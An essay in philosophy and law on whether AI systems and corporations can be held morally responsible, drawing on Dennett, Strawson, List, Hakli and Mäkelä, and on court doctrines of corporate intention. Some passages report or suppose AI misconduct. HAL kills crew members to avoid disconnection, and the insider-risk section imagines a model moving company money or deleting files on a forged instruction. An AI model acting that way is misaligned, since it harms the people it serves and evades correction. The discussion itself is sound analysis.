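Dennett never claimed that the intentional stance was enough for blame. In *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), he complained that Strawson and the brain researcher Donald MacKay had conflated the choice to treat something as rational with the choice to treat it as a person. MacKay had written that once we deal with a system on personal terms, it acquires claims on us, so we can't rightly dismantle it. Dennett replied that treating something as rational has no moral dimension. He saw nothing monstrous in taking apart a computer after playing chess with it, or even a robot after long conversations. Similarly, a hunter may track a tiger by asking what he would do if someone were hunting him. He may be reluctant to shoot so clever an animal, but he isn't inconsistent if he does.

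Dennett held that viewing something as a person is a further choice, which he called the personal stance. It presupposes the intentional stance and adds a moral commitment.

Dennett also equated Strawson's objective attitude with his own design and physical stances, which seems to be a mistake. Strawson says that one can fight or negotiate with a person while taking a wholly objective attitude, and doing either well requires working out what the other side wants and knows. The tiger hunter takes the intentional stance and the objective attitude at once, and so does the baker when she only wants to know how early to order. If the intentional stance is compatible with both of Strawson's attitudes, then taking it can't settle which attitude is appropriate. This strengthens Dennett's case for treating the choice of stance and the choice of attitude as separate.

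Dennett's example of a man called Tom shows what holding an agent to account adds to predicting it. A surgeon implants in Tom the belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. At a party Tom mentions the brother, finds that he can't name him, remembers growing up as an only child, and gives up the belief. If Tom had acted rashly because of the belief, Dennett would hold him responsible, since we oblige rational people to examine their relevant beliefs before doing anything important. If the surgeon had also altered Tom's memories so thoroughly that normal care wouldn't have exposed the fraud, Dennett would excuse Tom. Predicting what Tom will do requires knowing what he believes, and perhaps how firmly, but not whether he ought to have checked.

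In the same paper he described the second choice as relative to one's ends and not provably right or wrong. That leaves it unclear what would be wrong with blaming a chess computer. Dennett gives a much fuller account of what a person has to be like in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), which lists six conditions. A person is rational, has states such as beliefs that we can ascribe to it, and is the object of a certain stance. It can take that stance towards others, communicate in words, and be conscious of itself in a special way.

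Anything we can predict from the intentional stance meets the first three conditions, including a potted ivy that "seeks" the light. Taking the stance towards others requires beliefs or desires about beliefs or desires. Dennett discusses a dog who wanted her owner's chair. She scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. Perhaps she meant him to believe that she wanted to go out, or perhaps she had simply learned that scratching makes him stand up, which doesn't require any view of his beliefs. Yet Dennett is willing to say that a bird wants a fox to believe the bird's wing is broken, although the trick is instinctive. Nobody blames the bird for lying, so this kind of reciprocity can't be enough for responsibility.

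For communication, Dennett relies on Paul Grice, who held that a speaker must intend the hearer to respond partly because the hearer recognises that intention. A man who leaves the china his daughter broke where his wife will see it gives her information but doesn't tell her anything. For self-consciousness, Dennett turns to Elizabeth Anscombe and Harry Frankfurt. Anscombe thought that people can be responsible for an action only if they were aware of what they were doing. Dennett takes this awareness to matter because it lets people give their reasons, and lets others argue them into or out of things. Frankfurt thought that persons can want desires other than the ones that move them, as a smoker may wish he didn't want to smoke. Dennett adds that changing one's own desires in this way means reasoning with oneself as one would with somebody else.

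These abilities explain why it makes sense to make demands of some agents and not others. Wolves can learn to keep away from an electric fence, but a shepherd can't reason with them. If they come when he didn't expect them, he has to revise his expectations. When the mill breaks its promise to the baker, she can argue that its priorities were wrong, and the mill can change them because she is right.

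Dennett applied the idea to machines in a 1997 essay, reprinted as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020). He credits IBM's computer Deep Blue, not its designers, with beating Garry Kasparov in a game of chess in 1996. But he doesn't think Deep Blue could have done anything blameworthy, because it couldn't consider cheating and chess gave it no other way to do wrong. A human grandmaster might deserve blame for winning a game if losing it would have saved a life.

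Dennett calls higher-order attitudes, such as beliefs about one's own beliefs, a necessary condition of moral responsibility. The chess computer Deep Blue couldn't discuss its style of play or criticise its own way of searching for moves, so nobody would need to make excuses for it. HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, speaks of suspicions that it can't put out of its mind, and it can be insincere. So when HAL kills members of its crew after learning that they may disconnect it, Dennett takes seriously the excuses a lawyer might offer for it, including insanity, brainwashing and self-defense. HAL may not have known, for instance, that disconnection was reversible.

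Unlike Deep Blue, current language models can talk at length about what they have done and why. This removes one obvious reason for thinking that no machine can be held to account. We would still have to find out whether the reasons a model gives affect what it does, because if they don't, nobody could argue it out of anything.

### Norms within prediction

The intentional stance already relies on norms, because Dennett's method begins by asking what a rational agent ought to believe and want. If a chess program gives away its queen for nothing, its opponent calls the move a blunder and doesn't revise the standards of good chess. Predicting an agent therefore seems closer to making a demand of it than the baker's case suggested.

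A chess program that blunders hasn't wronged its opponent. The predictor also assumes rationality only for as long as the assumption is useful. If the program always loses its queen in the same position, a sensible opponent will stop expecting it to play the best move there and set the trap again. But the baker still has her claim against the mill even if she finds that the mill always ignores it.

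Victoria McGeer connects prediction and accountability more closely. On the usual view, people ascribe beliefs and desires to learn what others think and want and to predict what they will do. In *Mind-making practices*, McGeer (2015) argues that people also form and regulate their minds through this practice, according to norms they share and enforce. Fernández Castro, in *Regulation, Normativity and Folk Psychology*, notes that her view, like Dennett's, stresses the role of norms in understanding others.

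A child who says she is starving and then leaves her lunch will be told, "I thought you were hungry." She gradually learns what she has to do if she wants people to believe her when she says what she wants. Friends may similarly challenge an adult who calls a bridge unsafe but drives over it every morning. In *Enculturating folk-psychologists*, McGeer concludes that successful "mindreading" is largely a consequence of successful "mindshaping". People can read one another because they have spent years teaching one another to act in ways that others can understand.

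The mill's promise can be understood in the same way. The baker had reason to expect flour on Friday because the mill had promised it, and a firm's promises are a good guide to its conduct partly because customers complain when it breaks them. If customers never complained, the promise would give her much less reason to expect the flour. So holding agents to account can be part of what makes them predictable.

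Holding someone to account still requires prediction, since a parent can hardly correct what a child thinks without some idea of what that is. *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading* (Peters, 2018) defends the view that shaping minds and reading them complement each other. McGeer's argument also doesn't extend easily to everything that people predict. The shepherd's forecasts of the wolves don't depend on anyone having held the wolves to account. *The Folk Psychological Spiral*, however, argues that explaining behavior also serves to regulate it, and that this doesn't require language, so the practice may extend to beings that can't give their reasons. But regulating behavior doesn't always mean holding an agent to account, since a dog owner who scolds a puppy is mostly training it.

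So whether the line is one of kind or of degree depends on what it divides. If it divides the agents we can properly hold to account from the rest, it looks like one of degree. Strawson said that parents can't take either the objective or the participant attitude towards a young child in a pure form. They shift by stages from training the child to blaming it in earnest, and they often rehearse blame before it is quite appropriate. Dennett similarly thought that personhood is an ideal which human beings only approximate, and that any threshold for it would be arbitrary. He added that doubts about whether someone is a person arise just when they matter most, because evidence that someone knowingly and freely did wrong is also a reason to doubt that they are a person.

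Revising a prediction about someone seems different in kind from holding them to a rule. A father who has learned that his daughter won't be in bed by eight may plan his evening around that without changing her bedtime. He will hold her to that bedtime more seriously as she grows up, but his prediction about when she will go to bed never becomes a rule.

McGeer (2014) also reads Strawson's defense of blame as partly consequentialist, meaning that it rests in part on the good that blaming does. If that is right, it matters whether and how an agent responds to blame. Suppose the mill becomes punctual only because complaints are expensive to handle. The baker gets her flour, but her complaints have affected the mill much as the electric fence affects the wolves.

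### The model as an insider risk

Security staff use the term "insider risk" for the danger that someone with legitimate access will do damage, through error or malice or because an outsider has gained control of them. A company can treat an AI model as the same kind of risk by giving it only the access that a task requires, recording what it does, and making sure that an authorised person can stop it halfway through. To plan these measures, the staff need to ask what the model is trying to achieve, what it would do if it came across a password, and whether it would delete files if someone emailed it to say that the director wanted them gone. These are questions one asks about an agent, so the staff are taking the intentional stance. They are also taking what Strawson calls the objective attitude, which includes taking "precautionary account" of someone.

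Companies take similar precautions with people. They may require two signatures on a large payment even though the accountant has never done anything wrong and nobody resents her. So when staff guard against a model without blaming it, that doesn't show that blaming it would be a mistake.

The difference between predicting an agent and holding it to account shows after something goes wrong. If an accountant moves company money to a private account, the company will probably tighten its procedures, because it was too optimistic in predicting her behavior. It will also call her to a hearing, where she may show that a director lied to her about whose account it was. If she has no excuse, the company will dismiss her and think she deserved it. If an AI model moves the money, the staff will cut off its access, study the records and perhaps have it retrained. They will look for someone to blame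 among the people who gave it access to the bank. They may well ask the model why it moved the money, but they will use its answer only as evidence of the cause.

Suppose the model refuses to pay an invoice and points out that the supplier changed its bank details overnight. If the staff find this a good reason and rewrite the payment rule, they have let the model change their minds. Yet they may still feel no gratitude towards it, and they wouldn't have resented it if it had paid.

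## Arguments from agency to responsibility, for corporations and for AI systems

People who feel neither gratitude nor resentment towards an AI model often resent companies. They stay angry with an airline or a bank long after they have forgotten which employee they spoke to. Strawson traced responsibility to such feelings, and Tollefsen (2003), in *Participant reactive attitudes and collective responsibility*, argues that these feelings extend to collectives and justify holding collectives morally responsible. She calls this approach roundabout because it starts from how people treat groups rather than from what a group must be to deserve blame.

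### An argument from practice

Ritchie reports that Tollefsen's later book illustrates the argument with examples of people holding groups responsible, such as fining BP for spilling oil in the Gulf of Mexico and chastising the Catholic Church for covering up abuse. Tollefsen thinks philosophers should take these practices seriously, and she concludes that some groups can be morally responsible, or at least morally accountable.

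The argument seems to be that groups like BP and the Church are accountable because it makes sense to hold them to account. People complain to them, demand explanations, and impose penalties, much as they do with one another. This makes sense because a complaint to BP reaches somebody, gets an answer, and sometimes changes what BP does. If the practice makes sense, people don't need a theory of corporate minds before joining in.

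The Church is a better example than BP, because people can make BP pay without blaming it. People abused by priests often wanted the Church to admit what it had done, even when the priest and the bishop who protected him were both dead. That is hard to describe as a demand on any individual.

Still, European courts tried animals for centuries, and in 1386 a court in the Norman town of Falaise had a sow hanged for killing a child. If a settled practice of blame were enough for accountability, the sow would have been accountable. Tollefsen can reply that this practice didn't make sense, because the sow could neither understand the charge nor answer it. That seems right, but then BP is accountable because it can understand and answer charges, and people's blaming it is only evidence that it can.

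Strawson wouldn't have accepted a demand to justify the whole practice of blame from outside, since he thought human beings could hardly live without it. But he allowed argument about particular cases within the practice. Whether companies are proper targets of blame is one of those cases, so Tollefsen can't settle it by pointing to the practice as a whole.

For AI systems, the argument currently supports the opposite conclusion. A man who loses money through a chatbot's bad advice may get angry at the chatbot, but he complains to the company. List cites research finding that the public broadly does not think AI systems have free will. These habits could change quickly, and some firms would benefit if they did. If the practice of blaming something were enough to justify blaming it, a company could make its chatbot answerable for the company's mistakes by persuading enough customers to blame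 the chatbot.

### Foxes and hurricanes

List starts from the harm and asks who can be held responsible for it. He uses the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap. A gap arises when an entity that can act but that nobody counts as responsible performs an action, nobody else is fully responsible for that action, and a normal human being who had performed it would have been responsible.

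A hurricane can't create a responsibility gap on this definition because it doesn't act, but a fox can. When a fox kills hens, nobody else may be at fault, and a man who did the same would be to blame. Himmelreich accepts this result and sets it aside as less worrying than the others. But it shows that a gap can exist when nobody is available to take responsibility.

List says that a responsibility gap proves nothing about who is responsible. If a hurricane causes enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, it doesn't follow that the hurricane is responsible. *Group Responsibility* also gives a human example, in which a freak combination of crowds in a town centre causes a stampede and people get hurt, though the pedestrians, the police and the council all behaved reasonably. Nobody is to blame, and the crowd is much too loose a collection to be responsible itself. If no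 individual did wrong in the ferry disaster, someone who denies that companies can be responsible may say that it was like the stampede.

Hein Duijf, whose comments List reports, thinks that responsibility gaps still matter. If a theory of responsibility leaves a harm unaccounted for, and this seems wrong, the theory may need revising. But we could revise it by counting companies as responsible agents, by asking more of individuals, or by deciding that there was no gap after all. So a gap is a reason to look for a responsible company, but it doesn't show that there is one.

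List says that members are responsible for what a company does only if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it, or designed the organisation that did it, and that nothing guarantees their combined responsibility will match the harm. This seems to treat responsibility as a fixed amount divided among people. But if two men together push a boulder onto a third, each may be wholly to blame, so there may be no fixed total for the members' blame to fall short of. The worry about a shortfall is more convincing when List applies it to cases in which everyone did a little wrong, or nothing, and the result was terrible.

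With AI systems, the responsibility gap is supposed to come from unpredictability. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers and operators of learning machines can't in principle predict what the machines will do, and so can't be responsible for it. List thinks that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse them. This is surely right, because the owner of a savage dog can't predict whom it will bite but knows that it may bite someone. List himself compares makers and operators to parents, who help shape their children but don't normally answer for what the children do as adults. That comparison suits an AI system only once the system can answer for itself, which List still has to show.

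### Reasons that change conduct

List's three conditions for responsibility are moral agency, information and control. Moral agency is the hardest for both companies and machines to meet. He thinks well-organised companies can meet it and so be open to moral argument, or "conversable", since many have compliance departments and ethics committees that judge what the company may do.

List argues that a company can be conversable even if it is so only because the people in it are, as long as the conversability exists at the level of the company. His reason is that different mechanisms can produce the same capacity. He says the same about machines, which would need a mechanism of their own, and he sees no reason in principle why they couldn't have one.

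He says engineers could build it either by writing moral rules into a system or by training the system on many examples. A self-driving car might have to choose between hitting a child and swerving into a parked vehicle, and nobody could list all such situations in advance. Written rules make it easier to check beforehand what the car will do, but philosophers have never managed to reduce morality to a set of rules. Training may capture people's judgments better, but the car's behavior is then harder to verify.

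Language models can now discuss moral reasons fluently, and one can test whether the reasons affect what they do. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to offer cancelled appointments to whoever answers the telephone first, and a nurse points out that this is unfair to deaf patients. A system that grasped the reason would start texting deaf patients, and would presumably also notice that patients who work night shifts sleep through the calls. If the system had only learned to treat the word "deaf" as a special case, it would keep calling the night workers, and the nurse would have corrected its behaviour without reasoning with it.

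Companies can fail this test too. An ethics committee may write thoughtful reports that no manager reads. The company's moral judgments then have no more effect on its conduct than a chatbot's apology might have on the chatbot's.

### A licence to operate

List proposes that regulators let powerful organisations operate where the stakes are high only if they already have structures that make them fit to be held responsible. These organisations might also have to hold enough money or insurance to pay fines and compensation. For AI, he proposes that either the system itself must be fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives must take on full responsibility for it.

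If people want to use a machine that nobody can make moral, he suggests holding its owners or operators strictly liable, which would give them a reason to make it safe and to insure it. He also mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka to fit AI systems with an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision after an accident. These measures are meant to prevent people from escaping the consequences of a risky decision by handing it to a machine and saying that "the algorithm did it".

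In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, Michael Da Silva criticizes both halves of the rule. He thinks requiring machines to be moral is too demanding. Doctors and hospitals already injure and misdiagnose many patients, and a diagnostic system may do better without any grasp of morality. Banning such a system for lacking a conscience would lead to avoidable deaths. Regulators can instead test it and take it off the market if it proves dangerous.

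List would presumably answer that his rule doesn't ban it, because somebody else can accept liability. Da Silva objects that this is unfair. If, as the argument assumes, no human being is fully responsible for what the machine did, then making one person liable for all of the harm assigns them more responsibility than anyone has, merely so that there is someone to hold responsible. He adds that ordinary strict liability covers harms on a much smaller scale than an AI-guided military strike that goes wrong. It also isn't obvious who should be liable, since a medical system may keep learning after its programmers have lost touch with it, and the hospital that bought it may not notice every change.

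Da Silva argues that even if a developer who accepts liability in exchange for a licence has no grounds for complaint, we would still have to identify a person who could justifiably take on that role. The only plausible candidates he finds are the people who already answer for companies. In that case the rule is an application of corporate responsibility, and the comparison between companies and machines adds nothing to the argument.

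This objection depends on treating liability as a kind of blame. If strict liability only determines who bears a cost, a developer who sells a thousand diagnostic systems can pay for the one bad diagnosis in proportion to the profit, without any suggestion that it did wrong. Da Silva can still call the burden unfair, but it would then be unfair in much the same way as any other cost of doing business.

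His alternative for medical AI is no-fault insurance, under which an injured patient gets money and nobody is liable. This would compensate patients more reliably than lawsuits do. It wouldn't give developers the same reason to be careful that liability does, unless their premiums rose with the number of injuries. It also wouldn't help a patient who wants somebody to explain what happened. List could reasonably say that the insurance closes the gap in compensation but not the gap in responsibility.

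### Choice and control

List's later work on free will links being predictable as an agent more closely to being responsible, although he never claims that the first is enough for the second. On his definition, something has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative courses of action to choose from, and has causal control over what it does. List argues that anyone who explains a thing's behavior by its beliefs and goals is already treating it as having alternatives.

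A political scientist who explains why a woman voted for the Greens assumes that she could have voted for another party, that she compared the parties in light of what she wanted, and that she chose on that basis. If there had been no other party, there would be nothing to explain, since the question was why she voted for the Greens rather than for someone else. People ask the same kind of question about machines, such as why a self-driving car went through a junction when it could have stopped.

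Causal control means that the agent's own intentions make the difference to what happens. List's example is raising his arm to vote yes in a committee. His arm would have stayed down if he hadn't intended to vote yes, and it would still have gone up if he'd had the same intention in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of his brain isn't a good explanation of the vote, because many slightly different brain states would have led to the same vote.

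In *Do group agents have free will?* (2023), List applies the same tests to companies. A firm deciding whether to enter a new market could do either, and its decision makes the difference to whether it enters. Its managers' particular opinions usually make less difference, for the same reason that a person's exact brain states do. He also mentions Exxon, which made accurate climate predictions in the 1970s and 1980s and then spent decades publicly disparaging such science. Most of the people there have since been replaced, but few would say that this removes Exxon's responsibility.

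List argues that what a thing could have done depends on the level at which we describe it, so a computer that follows its program may still have been able to do something else. Suppose a machine has four detailed states. In states 1 and 2 it is considering an offer, in state 3 it accepts, and in state 4 it refuses. State 1 always leads to 3, and state 2 always leads to 4, so someone who knows the detailed state knows what will happen. But "considering the offer" covers both 1 and 2, so at that level of description the machine can either accept or refuse.

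Even things that make no choices can have that kind of openness. A fruit machine's "spinning" can lead to a win or a loss in the same way, and nobody thinks that the machine chooses. So the argument depends on whether we need to describe the thing as an agent. List thinks we don't for a simple chess computer, because a rule that assigns a move to every position explains its play equally well. This is hard to reconcile with Dennett's chess player, who had no practical way to use such a rule. List also notes that if we need to mention the program's goal to state the rule, we may not have eliminated choice. By his test, then, a very strong chess program might have some free will, which he allows comes in degrees.

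He doesn't think free will in his sense is enough to make something responsible. Great apes plausibly have it, but they lack the capacity for moral judgment. The argument could at most show that the intentional stance establishes control, which is one of the conditions for responsibility.

Successfully explaining behavior by beliefs and goals may not show even that an agent has choice and control. Suppose a man with a compulsion is washing his hands for the fortieth time today. His belief that they are contaminated and his desire for clean hands explain his behavior very well. This explanation treats washing as something he did instead of leaving the sink, and he wouldn't wash if he didn't intend to. Yet List holds that people who act from compulsion fail his conditions for free will. If successful explanation of this kind is good evidence of choice and control, the man seems to have both.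 If it isn't, then explaining a company or an AI system this way doesn't show that it has the control that responsibility requires.

List could answer that mentioning the man's disorder explains his behavior better, since evidence that would reassure other people doesn't stop him. This is a good answer, but it relies on how the man responds to reasons, and we can predict his behavior well without considering whether that response is sane.

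*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises List along related lines. It argues that he blurs the difference between functional autonomy, which is enough to explain what a system does, and the kind of free will that grounds responsibility. It warns of "algorithmic responsibility evasion", in which developers and institutions deflect blame by pointing to their system's agency. The paper places robust free will above functional autonomy, and moral responsibility above both. On its account, an agent with robust free will must be able to revise its ultimate ends in the light of what it values. The paper holds that this ability presupposes consciousness and attitudes such as resentment, and concludes that no present AI system has it, including the most advanced language models.

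The charge of blurring is a little unfair, because List says plainly that free will isn't enough for responsibility, and he proposed his licensing rule partly to stop people from using algorithms to avoid responsibility. But the warning about how others may use his work is fair, since a company's lawyer who reads that a system has free will is likely to ignore the qualifications.

The requirement that agents be able to revise their ultimate ends deserves more attention than the word "consciousness", because it specifies an ability the agent must have. It is also a high standard, since many decent adults never revise their ultimate ends, though perhaps they could. If consciousness is necessary as well, companies don't qualify either, unless the consciousness of their members counts. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) uses the argument from practice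 again to deny that consciousness is necessary, on the ground that people blame and boycott companies while knowing that companies aren't conscious. But if consciousness were a condition of responsibility, those boycotts would show only that people often overlook this condition, or that they are really angry with the directors.

### Ann, Beth and the robot

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä deny that either companies or robots are responsible in their own right and, unusually, give a different reason for each. Their case against companies starts from members' control. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), they argue that a company's basic purpose is the one for which individuals set it up, that those individuals also designed the procedure by which it might reflect on that purpose, and that it can act only through what its members knowingly do.

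List and Pettit pointed to cases where a company's judgment differs from its members' judgments. Hakli and Mäkelä see these differences as part of the company's design. If the directors adopt a rule that makes the company buy warning lights that most of them think useless, the company is following the rule, as they set it up to do. For Hakli and Mäkelä, a company that gets its independence from its members in this way is their subordinate, and blaming it would be unfair.

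This fits a small firm whose founders still run it, but it is less convincing for a railway whose founders died a century ago. When the present staff joined, the company already had its purposes and rules, which most of them couldn't change. Hakli and Mäkelä can say that the members as a whole still could. But if no member can do it alone, and they can do it together only through the company's own procedures, it is unclear whether the members control the company or the company controls them.

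Hakli and Mäkelä admit that this argument doesn't fully apply to robots, which at some point begin to act without continuous human control. Critics often say that robots lack some capacity, such as emotion or the ability to reflect on their own beliefs, and engineers promise to include it in the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that robots are conscious, have emotions, reflect on their values and foresee the consequences of what they do. They argue that such robots still might not be responsible, because it matters how the robots acquired these capacities.

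They rely on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth, her equally talented colleague, has decided after years of reflection that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who remove Beth's values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their minds are alike in every relevant way.

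Hakli and Mäkelä suggest that a robot's maker resembles the dean. A robot that learns must have some objective, such as a reward to maximise, before it can learn anything. Its makers chose that objective and the robot can't get rid of it. Mele calls such attitudes compelled, even in an agent that never had other values for anyone to remove. So whatever the robot does because of them isn't fully its own. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with a soldier's son who could shed what his father had instilled in him. He grows up to be a mercenary, comes to hate the killing, and becomes a peace activist.

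The obvious objection is that nobody chooses their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that only some kinds of outside shaping are a problem, but then they have to say which. People don't choose to want to avoid pain and can't stop wanting to, so if an inborn, unshakeable motive is enough to excuse a robot, it excuses the mercenary as well. Hakli and Mäkelä could say that human motives are many and often conflict, which lets people turn some against others. A robot with a single reward does differ in this way, though an engineer could presumably build one with several.

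Their description of learning also suits some machines better than others. In much of today's training, the reward is a signal that engineers use to adjust a model, and the finished model may never receive it again. What the model then pursues, if anything, is whatever the training happened to produce, and this may not be what its makers intended. It would be strange to say that the makers had planted a goal in it that they neither chose nor wanted. (For Mele, however, an attitude can be compelled even if no agent was behind it, so this may not be enough to save the model's autonomy.)

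*Designing responsible agents* directly answers Hakli and Mäkelä, arguing that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility. It holds that they are most like the agents in what philosophers call design cases, rather than victims of brainwashing. The best-known design case is also Mele's. A goddess assembles a fertilised egg in a world where everything follows from what came before, knowing that it will grow into a thoughtful man called Ernie who will do one particular thing thirty years later. Ernie has a normal life and thinks for himself. Some people feel that he can't be responsible for an act that someone planned before his birth. Others see no difference between Ernie and an ordinary, unplanned man in the same world, and conclude that both are responsible.

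Ernie is a better model for the robot than Beth is. What the dean did to Beth was wrong largely because it destroyed the life and values she already had, and neither Ernie nor the robot had a prior life or values to destroy.

### Members and makers

Hakli and Mäkelä treat a company's human members as a reason not to blame the company, whereas Courtenage treats them as a reason to blame it. He compares designing anything artificial to covertly manipulating a person, because the designer fixes what it will want and how it will choose. He distinguishes this from merely limiting someone's options. Someone who can choose only between two ways to hurt a man, and picks one that they truly want, may be to blame, but someone who has been made unable to conceive of doing anything but hurting him is not. Courtenage thinks design manipulates machines in this way, and would do the same to companies if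 their choices didn't depend on human members who keep their own ability to choose. He allows that a machine's makers might specify so little, and so abstractly, that the machine has enough freedom to be responsible.

List and Da Silva agree that people are parts of a company but only causes of an AI system. List thinks this makes the AI system more independent than the company, whereas Da Silva thinks it undermines the comparison. Companies assign particular members to answer for them, and those members agreed to the role, but nobody has that role for an AI system. The same difference therefore makes an AI system seem a better candidate for blame than a company if independence matters, but a worse one if it matters that there are people inside who can internalise the blame.

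When somebody complains to a company, a clerk may read the letter, see that the writer has suffered an injustice, and argue with a manager until the company changes its policy. The company then responds to a moral reason because the clerk did. As Courtenage reports, the philosopher Stephanie Collins holds that responsibility requires a felt awareness that one will do wrong. She thinks that companies can have this awareness through their members and that machines lack it. On this view, a company's capacity for responsibility depends on its members, and a machine has no members to provide it.

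A company that borrows its members' understanding may still understand, just as a judge who relies on an interpreter still understands the witness. But the judge could in principle have learned the language, whereas a company without people couldn't do anything at all. So Hakli and Mäkelä can say that the clerk was answerable all along. However, although the clerk could see that the policy was unjust, the clerk didn't adopt it and may not have had the authority to change it. Only the company could put it right.

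Suppose the electricity company, where only the billing system has a record of what a customer owes, also replaces its complaints staff with AI models. A customer writes that she has been charged for a flat she left in March. A model reads the letter, accepts her reason, refunds her, and corrects the rule that caused the mistake for everyone else who moved. From outside, the company is as conversable as before. List should agree that it is, since he holds that it doesn't matter how a company's conversability comes about. But then the models seem to have supplied what the clerk used to supply, and it becomes difficult to deny that a machine could have the same capacity outside the company.

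Someone who finds this unacceptable has to say that the human beings were essential. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* argues this about a future Boeing made up of both people and AI agents. The remaining people could still give Boeing moral understanding. But an agent is culpable for an act only if it was able to apply that understanding to the act, and a mixed group can do this only if people play an appropriate part in bringing the act about. Mixed groups may therefore often not be culpable for their acts, however bad.

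A company could then make itself blameless for a whole class of decisions by taking people out of them. The natural reply is that people chose to make this change, and that the company is to blame for that choice if it could have foreseen the result. This reply works well when an electricity company automates its refunds and hundreds of customers get wrong bills within a month, but less well when the change was sensible, the system ran properly for ten years, and the harm came from something nobody had thought of.

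In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä reject some philosophers' suggestion that a robot might bear part, though never all, of the responsibility for what it does together with human beings. They argue that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either. Their later paper with Telakivi, Kokkonen and other colleagues, *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, considers people who use AI as an extension of their own thinking. It finds that such tools can widen what a person is able to do as a moral agent, but can also undermine the person's autonomy and so reduce their responsibility. This may happen to a clerk who has relied on a model's judgment for years and can no longer tell when a letter they sign is unjust.

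## How the law attributes intention to corporations and to machines

Many legal rules apply only if the defendant knew or intended something. When the defendant is a company, a court has to decide what the company knew or intended, whether or not philosophers agree that companies have minds. Courts have mostly done this by treating a senior person's mind as the company's. Some have added together what different employees knew, and a few judges now infer a company's intentions from the way it runs its business.

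### The mind of a senior person

English criminal courts long relied on the identification doctrine, under which a company has a guilty mind only if someone senior enough to count as the company has one. This rule ended the Herald prosecution. The House of Lords applied it in a smaller case, Tesco v Nattrass, in 1971. A Tesco supermarket had a poster advertising cheap washing powder. The cheap packets ran out, an assistant put out ordinary ones, and the shop charged a customer the ordinary price. The manager should have noticed. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the offence was the fault of "another person". The judges accepted that the manager was another person because he was not senior enough to count as the company.

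The doctrine makes small firms easier to convict than large ones, because the owner of a garage often deals with customers, while a director of a supermarket chain probably has no direct part in individual sales. Judges and Parliament have since loosened it. In the Meridian case of 1995, the Privy Council held that an investment company knew about a shareholding because the manager who had bought it knew, though the board did not. A British statute of 2007 lets a court convict a company of manslaughter for gross failings in how its senior managers organised its activities, so prosecutors no longer have to find one guilty director. Since 2023 a company has also been guilty of fraud, bribery and other economic crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within their authority, and a government bill of 2025 proposed extending this rule to every crime.

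The identification doctrine has little in common with interpretivism, and it suits people who think that a company's mind is only its members' minds. The court interprets a human being in the ordinary way, and a legal rule then attributes that person's state of mind to the company. The court doesn't ask what would best explain the company's own conduct. If Tesco's shops had overcharged people for washing powder every week, an outsider could safely have predicted that they would do it again, but the pattern wouldn't have shown what any director knew.

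### Adding up what employees know

American federal courts attribute knowledge to companies more broadly, because they treat what any employee learns on the job as known to the company. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, went further in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions, a customer named James McDonough gave one teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single sum of cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals, although banks had to report any cash withdrawal above $10,000. To convict the bank, the jury had to find that its failure to report was wilful.

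The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew in the course of their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew the rule. The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeal judges answered that companies routinely divide knowledge among their employees, so a company can't plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had all of it.

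An interpretivist should reject the collective knowledge rule, which credits a company with the sum of what its employees know, as a theory of group belief. Suppose a teller knows that a customer has just taken out $25,000 with three cheques, a lawyer at head office knows that three cheques can count as one withdrawal, and the two never speak. Anyone who thinks the bank knows it must report the withdrawal and wants to obey the law will expect a report, but the bank won't file one. The interpreter could say instead that the bank knows and doesn't care, but then a telephone call between the teller and the lawyer would make no difference, and presumably it would. So by Dennett's test the bank doesn't know. The rule makes more sense as a way of deciding who bears the risk that employees won't share what they know, and there is a good case for putting that risk on the company, since it divided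 up the work.

The jury could find that the bank acted wilfully if some employee did, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The judge didn't tell the jury to add up employees' intentions. To assess indifference, the jury was to consider how the bank informed its staff of the law, whether it checked on them, and how it responded to new information. Here the court came close to interpreting the bank as a whole. Staff had speculated that McDonough was a bookmaker. Investigators told the bank in August 1984 that his withdrawals were reportable, but it reported none of the earlier ones until May 1985, after receiving a grand jury subpoena.

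The evidence hardly required adding up what different employees knew. A former teller testified that a head teller had known the withdrawals were reportable and had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Yet the jury acquitted that head teller and her colleague of helping the bank break the law. It also acquitted McDonough and convicted only the bank.

### Reading a company's intentions from its systems

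The High Court of Australia has gone further than any other court towards treating companies as interpretable agents, in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The case concerned Captain Cook College, which sold online diplomas costing up to $20,000. The government lent students the fees and paid the money straight to the college. Students who were still enrolled on a set date, two weeks into a unit, owed the government the fee for that unit plus 20%, even if they had never logged in. The college found most of its students through recruitment agents, who earned a 20% commission once a student had passed that date.

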